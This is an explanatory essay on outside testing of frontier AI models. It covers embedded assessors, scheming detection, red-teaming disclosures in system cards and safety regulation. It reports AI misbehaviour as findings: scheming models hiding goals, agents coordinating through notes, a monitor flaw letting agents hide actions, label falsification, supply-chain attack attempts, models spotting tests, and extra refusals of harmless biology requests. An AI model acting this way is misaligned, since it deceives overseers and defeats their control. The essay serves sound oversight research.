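Oscar O'Rahilly, one of Siren's developers, thinks extra training against rule-breaking could be a main reason for the improvement. He may well be right, but a model that had learned to spot a baited sandbox would produce similar figures.

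## When do outside testers come in, and what can they see?

Knowing how a developer trained a model helps testers tell whether it has become safer or only better at spotting tests. Until recently, developers rarely shared this information with outsiders. Outside testers usually started work shortly before a release, when the model was nearly finished.

### Days or weeks before a launch

Developers invite outsiders partly to check their own judgement. OpenAI calls outside assessment a protection against "self-confirmation". Governments have also arranged access. In 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Outside testers have been given anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days.

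In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If such discoveries come at random times, after 60 days on average, a one-week test would catch about 11% of them and a three-week test about 30%.

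OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, and its head of safety systems said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This answer is fair for tests a program can repeat, but less convincing for discoveries that depend on a person getting to know a model.

METR's 2025 reports show what outside testers could see. METR said it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time, using only simple agent software, and expected that more effort would bring out higher performance. For GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI let METR read the model's written reasoning and answered questions about the model's training, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report.

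By 2026 some outside testers could also compare versions of a model. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its tests, records that in April Apollo examined a "representative final checkpoint" of GPT-5.5 alongside previous checkpoints and older models.

### The argument for coming in earlier

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face attack, because these arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a developer uses a model internally, for example if the model tampers with its successor. Risk also depends on company procedures that a test of the model alone can't reveal, such as whether monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to warnings.

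Outside testing is harder when a model can recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) applies this argument to *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A scheming model can escape detection only if it chooses the right times to act on those goals and people can't interpret its reasoning. An early checkpoint might write openly that it is behaving well only to avoid being retrained. If the developer then trains the model not to write such things, the final checkpoint may seem well behaved whether or not its goals have changed, and the early checkpoint may be the best remaining evidence of scheming.

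Apollo describes three levels of access:

- **Checkpoint tests** let outsiders question intermediate versions of a model. A developer worried about secrecy could run the outsiders' tests itself and return the answers, though outsiders could then not easily follow up on a surprising result.
- **Data inspections** cover the training tasks, the rewards and the records of what the model did. They can show whether training actually rewarded bad behaviour.
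- **Process reviews** cover what the developer did when something went wrong. A developer that keeps training away suspicious reasoning may be teaching the model to hide it, even if each correction seems sensible.

Developers have good reason to guard their training data and methods. Training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer can protect it by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much is copied elsewhere. An important training method may be short enough to explain in two sentences, in which case only a confidentiality agreement protects it. However, outside testers could do much of their work during training, so that work need not delay a release as a last-minute test does.

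Apollo wants to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. It also admits it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. Earlier access won't help if a model never shows any sign of scheming.

### Would earlier access have caught the known failures?

Apollo's claim applies even more strongly to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the activity, so a test before public release would never have taken place.

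The kind of early access still matters. An outsider who questioned one checkpoint at a time would probably have missed the message board, because the model needed shared storage and other agents to create it. The training records did contain the agents' notes. But if one record in 10,000 had such a note, a person reading 300 at random would have had a 3% chance of finding one, and would have had to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. An assessor inside the company therefore still needs to work at scale, by reading many records rather than making many attacks.

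Even then, someone has to act on what the testers find. OpenAI's own staff noticed the notes in May and let an evaluation continue after an alert in June, so an outsider who saw the same things might not have changed anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

Testers with access to the test set-up can sometimes find a problem that would otherwise take a very large number of runs to detect. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. At that rate, roughly one in 47,000, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have about a 2% chance of including a case. Irregular, a company that supplies test environments, later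 traced its customers' public disclosures to one issue in a single scenario. Someone who checked that scenario's internet connection could have found the danger without running a model.

A reviewer who knew about the new thumbs-up reward might also have found GPT-4o's flattery easier to foresee, and could have asked for a sycophancy test.

Earlier access would help less with jailbreaks, because developers finish their safeguards late. Skilled testers, and sometimes a large crowd, still have to attack the final version, so embedded assessors should supplement the testers at release.

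### The first assessors inside OpenAI

In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a way OpenAI's programming agents might bypass security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions.

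Two people working full time for those three weeks would have put in about 250 hours. No public competition of any size could have found the same faults, because its participants would not have had the code. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a larger programme with four organisations. The table draws on the terms that OpenAI and the assessors published, many of which thezvi quotes.

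| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
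| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

Apollo Research's assignment follows four claims it set out in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). A developer should be able to show that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Each claim needs different evidence. For instance, training records are relevant to the first, while the third requires records of what models did for OpenAI's staff.

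For this work, OpenAI agreed to provide code, datasets, training records with the model's available reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

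The rules on publication are similar. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for removals simply because a finding is unwelcome. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions, a right that *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls "meta-transparency".

That is better than what METR and Redwood had in the summer pilot. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. In their separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues could at least state that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

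**Conversations with staff** come under a stricter rule. If an engineer casually mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks and misunderstandings, but it could also reduce an important lead to a vague statement in the report.

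### How far this is from an employee's access

On 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes several researchers who think the November programme falls well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Those who can must mostly speak to people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

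OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to more employees. Companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, which is a reasonable concern when the same few organisations work for several developers. But this concern doesn't fully explain why the tasks are narrow. thezvi observes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

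The scope was still in dispute in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. An OpenAI employee known as roon answered that this one part was a frontier model's complete training run, according to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), an Arabic news report.

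Even if roon is right, one complete run would not settle all four claims. It could show what training rewarded in that model, but OpenAI's staff use other models too. The July attack came mainly from a research model that few people outside OpenAI would have thought to choose beforehand. An assessor limited to one model could miss problems that start in another.

### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic made its pledge before OpenAI and described access comparable to an employee's, including observing training and speaking with staff. By early October 2026, it had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.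 METR was separately investigating Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents.

Anthropic's promise of employee-level access is broader on paper than OpenAI's programme, but Anthropic acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding were not yet settled. The promise is hard to compare with OpenAI's detailed restrictions until evaluators report what they could see.

The timing of outside testing may matter as much as its breadth. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that Anthropic had introduced a 14-day interval before newly trained frontier models can be used for research. If outsiders could test a model during those two weeks, they would see it before it began helping to build its successor. Testing before public release may be too late for that.

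### Money, size and the freedom to speak

A company that pays its evaluator can also decline to hire it again. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. According to a report cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying its evaluator Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire refused. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence, but the possibility of another offer still creates a conflict of interest. OpenAI's protocols provide for disclosing conflicts and for cooling-off periods.

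Non-profits that raise their own money avoid this problem but still depend on the developer for access. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model. Paying evaluators from a common fund would make their next contract depend less on a favourable report, but it wouldn't give them a right to access.

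The teams are also small. Apollo's six people, each working 160 hours a month, would have about 3,840 hours in four months, close to the estimated total effort in Anthropic's public jailbreak test. Those hours should accomplish more with training records and expert help than they would in a public chat window, but a developer's agents can produce more records in a day than six people could read in years. More access also does not make a test's results apply everywhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from such results beyond the specific settings of the test.

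In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to embedding assessors.

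Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals. Either way, employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less, which makes the restrictions on Slack and conversations a bigger problem for assessors. Assessors can learn from records what a model did, but they often need an employee to explain which records are missing.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

The best available count comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. They identified 1,120 findings, of which 211 described a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer. In 179 of these, the hazard met their criteria for significant risk.

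For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Such a response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

Companies may have acted on some of the other 154. A developer might fix a fault without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the people who found the fault. If companies dealt with half of the 154 this way, the real response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. The count covers published findings, and developers may respond more readily to what testers tell them privately before a launch. For example, OpenAI reproduced and blocked the jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.6.

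The study is therefore strong evidence that the public usually can't see a response, though it is only weak evidence of how often one exists. Government responses were only slightly more visible. Casper and colleagues documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 hazards, and only one case involved binding action.

Letting the same outside testers test again would resolve much of the uncertainty. METR and Redwood could have checked whether OpenAI's patches worked, but their pilot had ended. A few days of retesting after each set of repairs would take far less work than the original search, since the testers would already know where to look.

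## What do the published reports tell a reader?

Most people learn about a developer's red-teaming from the system card, which the developer writes itself. Suppose a developer reports that outside experts attacked the model and found no universal jailbreak. The experts could have been four specialists who spent a month testing the finished product, or forty volunteers who spent an afternoon testing an early checkpoint with different filters. A reader needs nine facts to tell such cases apart.

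### A checklist, tried on GPT-6 Astra

The last column of the table lists what OpenAI discloses in the part of GPT-6 Astra's system card that covers red-teaming for jailbreaks.

| Fact | Why a reader needs it | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and their skill | Experts find attacks that beginners miss | Four unnamed private firms with experience of OpenAI's models; no number of people |
| Hours | Some attacks take days to develop | 200,000 GPU-hours for part of the automated search; no human hours |
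| Attempts | They determine how rare a failure the test could detect | Not given |
| Checkpoint | Another version may behave differently | Not given |
| Safeguards on or off | A strong filter can hide a weak model | On |
| Stopping rule | Testers who stop at the first good result will overstate safety | Not given |
| Findings | "No serious findings" depends on what counts as serious | New jailbreaks from OpenAI's own search, but not how many; none from the four firms that met OpenAI's criteria |
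| Repairs | A known fault may still be open | OpenAI added mitigations but doesn't describe them |
| Retest | A repair may not work | Still under way at publication |

Readers can easily overlook the rule a developer used to decide when to stop testing. Suppose a model fails in 1% of attempts, and its developer tests it in rounds of 100 attempts, repairing any failures after each round and stopping after the first round with none. Even if none of the repairs works, the developer has about a 90% chance of getting a clean round within five rounds. A system card that reported only the last round would make the model look much safer than it is.

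The four firms' result is also limited to jailbreaks that make Astra do things OpenAI's policies forbid without greatly reducing its capabilities. For hacking, the firms measured capability with ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The criterion is reasonable, because a jailbreak that leaves the model confused isn't much use to a criminal. But the firms may have found many partial jailbreaks that didn't meet it.

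OpenAI's own search did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. Its red-teamers had an advantage, since they could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. The firms could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked them, which is still more than a customer can. A reader who saw only the firms' result would get too favourable an impression.

This part of the card includes no jailbreak test by AISI, which had broken GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round before launch. Without one, readers lack the most useful comparison for judging whether the safeguards had improved. The omission doesn't mean that AISI was refused access or that it failed to break Astra.

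The card documents another outside test much better. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra, and for two of them it could run large numbers of tests and read the model's reasoning. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Because OpenAI gives these counts, a reader can check the comparison. Sol's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 46%, but even the low end is far above Astra's 0.17%. OpenAI also includes Apollo's warning that low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the test was short and Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

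### What totals leave out

OpenAI has described its human testers in less detail over time, at least for jailbreaks. In 2024, OpenAI gave the checkpoint and type of access for each phase of GPT-4o's red-teaming. GPT-5's system card, from August 2025, gave totals of more than 9,000 hours of work and over 400 outside testers. The Astra card's section on jailbreaks gives no such totals.

GPT-5's totals show that the testing was more than a token effort, but they average only about 22 hours per tester. If an attack takes one person 40 hours of uninterrupted work to develop, 400 people with 22 hours each may all miss it. Totals also don't show how much of the work overlapped. Nine thousand hours of attacks in English would reveal very little about how the model responds in Swahili. A reader would learn more from a breakdown by subject, language and type of access, even if the total were smaller.

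Computing time is even harder to interpret. The 200,000 GPU-hours in the Astra card are measured in A100 equivalents and cover only what Astra itself used in one part of the search, excluding the models that wrote the attacks. OpenAI could have made 72 million attempts if each was a short exchange that took ten seconds of GPU time, or 200,000 if each was a long hacking task that took an hour.

OpenAI reported more than 700,000 GPU-hours for GPT-5.6, but the lower figure for Astra doesn't necessarily mean it tested that model less. OpenAI says the Astra figure is a partial count and that its newer attackers find more with the same computing power. That may well be true, and if efficiency changes from one model to the next, GPU-hours are a poor way to compare how thoroughly OpenAI tested them.

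### How the choice of measure changes the impression

A developer can choose among several accurate figures for the same model. VentureBeat took four prompt injection success rates from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card.

| Setting | Safeguards | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Off | 200 | 0% |
| Graphical interface | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface | On | 200 | 57.1% |
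| Graphical interface | Off | 200 | 78.6% |

Anthropic published all of these figures, so a reader could see the whole range, but an advertisement could quote only the first and still be accurate. The number of attempts alone can greatly change how safe a model appears. For Opus 4.5, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 4.7% after one attempt and 63% after a hundred.

The Astra card has a similar contrast. In OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attack queries, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold. In Gray Swan's test, which gave the attacker 15 attempts at each scenario, the attacker's success rate fell from 27.0% with Sol to 8.5% with Astra, or about threefold. The two tests used different attacks, so the results don't contradict each other. Gray Swan's test is closer to the situation of a company whose agent reads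 hostile web pages all day.

Gray Swan's 8.5% is an average across types of harmful behaviour, so it could also hide a weak spot. Attackers might succeed 8.5% of the time with every type, or every time with about one type in twelve and never with the others. In the second case, an attacker who knew which type worked would always succeed. Readers therefore need the highest success rate for any one type as well as the average.

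Testing models on prompts that defeated an older model exaggerates the newer one's improvement. In one test of biological misuse, Astra refused 97.3% of jailbreak prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol only 5.8%. But OpenAI had used attacks designed to break earlier models, and notes that the older models' low scores were expected. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of prompts, independently of each other. If the test contains only prompts that broke the first model, the first will score 0% and the second about 90%. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half the prompts from an attacker not used in training. Astra's improvement is probably real, but the gap between 5.8% and 97.3% is not a fair measure of its size.

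Who decides what a model should refuse also matters. In OpenAI's own test of severe biological requests, Astra responded safely 99.8% of the time, even without filters. The non-profit SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on, and Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse. Some of the difference may come from disagreement about which requests are dangerous. In its earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio also noted that the answers a model does give vary considerably in risk. Astra blocked 4.7% of SecureBio's harmless requests, up from 1% for Sol, so part of the gain in safety made the model less useful to ordinary biologists.

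Results from before and after a repair can give opposite impressions of the same model. AISI broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round, and OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks that AISI reported. When OpenAI tried old cyber jailbreaks on Astra, none produced a qualifying exploit. This is good evidence that the old repairs still work, but not that Astra would resist a new attack.

Reports can give different figures for the same behaviour in the same model. OpenAI's card says Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) of AISI's simulation. AISI's account, published later the same month, gives 29.2%. The two figures may cover different scenarios or count different actions as an attack, and a reader can't tell which from the percentages alone.

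### Comparing one card with another

Cards from different companies rarely use the same measures. VentureBeat put Anthropic's rate for blocking prompt injections during tool use (96%, or 99.4% with extra safeguards) beside OpenAI's score of 0.86 for how well older models followed system instructions over developer instructions. These figures measure different abilities, so the higher one doesn't indicate a safer model.

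Results that look comparable may come from different sets of attacks. The Decoder reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, and the equivalent figure for Astra is 8.5%. A reader would have to check that both companies used the same attacks before concluding that Opus 5 is four times as resistant. Astra faced 1,810 attacks chosen from Gray Swan's competitions in early 2026, with its safeguards on. A newer or harder selection could change the rate even if the model stayed the same.

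Scores can shift even within one card. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI had added six entries to the Astra card's change log. In one of them, OpenAI reported that it had rerun several alignment tests in slightly updated versions. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refused permission in 5% of runs in the first version and 7.3% in the updated one, although OpenAI mentions no change to Sol. A reader who compared Sol's old score with a new model's score from the updated test would mistake part of that change for a difference between the models. The change log lets readers avoid this mistake, which is a good reason for every card to have one.

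Another problem is that some conclusions in Anthropic's cards depend on tests of other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. The card for Opus 4.8 relies partly on the same kind of comparison, in which Anthropic concluded that the model does not go beyond Claude Mythos Preview. These comparisons save a lot of repeated work, and a less capable model is often less dangerous. But a weaker model may be easier to jailbreak, so the comparisons are better evidence of what a model can do than of how well its safeguards hold.

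A reader may also have to consult Anthropic's Risk Reports, which cover several models at once. One covers Anthropic's bug bounty, its rapid response to new threats and changes to its protections since the previous report. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers readers to the August 2026 report, in which Anthropic expressed greater uncertainty after models misbehaved in cyber tests. Someone who read only an earlier model's card would miss that change.

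### What the rules require

Governments have begun to require some of this information.

| Rule | In force | Duties on testing | Duties on disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Carry out and document adversarial tests; under the Code, also use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions | Send a full report on the model to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary where this is needed to assess or reduce the risk |
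| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Write and follow a safety framework | Publish the framework; at or before each release, summarise the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Write and follow a safety framework | Publish the framework; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |

The EU rules in the table apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

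None of these rules sets a minimum number of testers or attempts, or a fixed sequence of tests. The Code comes closest. Under it, developers should allow enough time to do each evaluation properly, with at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most. Apollo's three days with Astra were far shorter, but the 20 days aren't binding, and a developer can count the time its own staff spend on tests.

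The Code also requires developers to give the AI Office more information than the public gets. Their reports to the Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. Five samples are enough to notice a badly designed test or a careless grader, but far too few to check a failure rate, because a fault affecting 1% of answers would appear in five random ones only about 5% of the time.

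In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published the model card. California's SB 53 now requires the report by the time the model is released, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Summaries can still leave out most of the checklist. For example, a developer could write "Outside experts tested the model for cyber misuse, and we judged the remaining risk acceptable," which gives some information about the results and the role of outsiders but none about hours, attempts or retests.

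OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves as both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary that the EU Code calls for. It covers smaller-scale harm than the company's Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI treats the abilities found in a one-off test as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. It also has human experts red-team its models to check the results of its automated tests. These principles are sound, but they don't commit OpenAI to any particular amount of red-teaming.

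### How much the companies' own frameworks promise

Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework can face fines of up to $1 million per violation. How much this protects the public depends on what the company commits to in its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

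Of the twelve companies, Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Any of them could have scored 54% by adopting the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

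Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance, for example through open-ended red-teaming. They mostly promised to test for known dangers such as biological weapons and hacking. A company could keep that promise in full without ever looking for the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate", so they could hardly break these promises. A penalty for breaking the framework could encourage lawyers to make the next version vaguer, although this would risk public criticism. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, so a reader usually can't tell what test result would have stopped a release.

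These scores should be read with some caution. The researchers did the study at SaferAI, which had earlier proposed the risk management scheme behind the criteria. A different scheme would have given different scores. They also scored what the companies promise in their documents rather than what they do, so a company with careful testers and a short policy would score badly. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its 34% applies to an earlier version.

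A second approach is to standardise how developers report their tests. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard, drawn up after consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It starts with benchmarks for chemical and biological risks and includes a three-page template. Under the standard, developers should explain, among other things, what a test measures, which version of the model they tested, how they tried to bring out its full abilities and how human experts performed on the same questions.

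A report that followed STREAM would answer several questions on the checklist, and filling in a three-page form would be little work for a company that already publishes a 200-page card. But STREAM is written for benchmarks. A benchmark has a fixed list of questions, so its report doesn't need to cover how attackers learned from refusals or why they stopped. A version for red-teaming would also need to cover the testers' skill and access, the number of attempts, the stopping rule and the history of repairs.

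### Reasons for leaving details out

Some red-teaming findings could be used to hurt people, and it would be irresponsible to publish them in full. OpenAI had Astra attack widely used software in a laboratory, and the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system. OpenAI reported the flaws to the people who maintain the software but withheld the products' names and the attack methods, because users might not have installed fixes yet. It also keeps its detailed scenarios for biological attacks private, although it showed them to selected outside experts.

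Details of safeguards can help attackers as well. If a card explained which layer of filters had missed a jailbreak, criminals would know which layer to target. Publishing a test can also spoil it for later models, as happened when the ExploitGym agents had read the paper about the test.

But most of the checklist carries little of this danger. A jailbreaker gains almost nothing from learning that 12 people spent 600 hours on a near-final checkpoint, or that they planned to stop after a fixed number of attempts. The time needed to find a jailbreak is more sensitive, because a short time might encourage others to try. OpenAI still published that AISI took six hours to find one for GPT-5.5, though only after changing the safeguards, so it evidently considered this risk acceptable.

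The case for keeping an unrepaired flaw secret usually weakens with time. In software security, researchers often give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. Jailbreaks only partly fit this custom, because a developer can block one wording without removing the weakness behind it. OpenAI calls jailbreaks "endemic" to AI models. If developers wait for a complete repair, they may never publish. They could instead state how many serious findings remain unresolved and how old the oldest is, without describing any of them.

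Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report with redactions, while OpenAI describes the Astra card's chapter on safeguards as a public summary of an internal report. Both approaches protect sensitive details, but only redactions show a reader where something was left out. The internal report informed OpenAI's decision to release Astra, so the people who made that decision had evidence that a reader of the card can't assess.

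People outside the company can check the missing parts if they have the right to see them. The AI Office can do this for the reports it receives, and embedded assessors may sometimes explain how removals affect their conclusions. SB 53 allows companies to remove from the documents they must publish any trade secrets and any information that would endanger public safety or security. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This duty covers only information the law requires them to publish, so a company can leave the number of attempts out of a system card without noting the omission.
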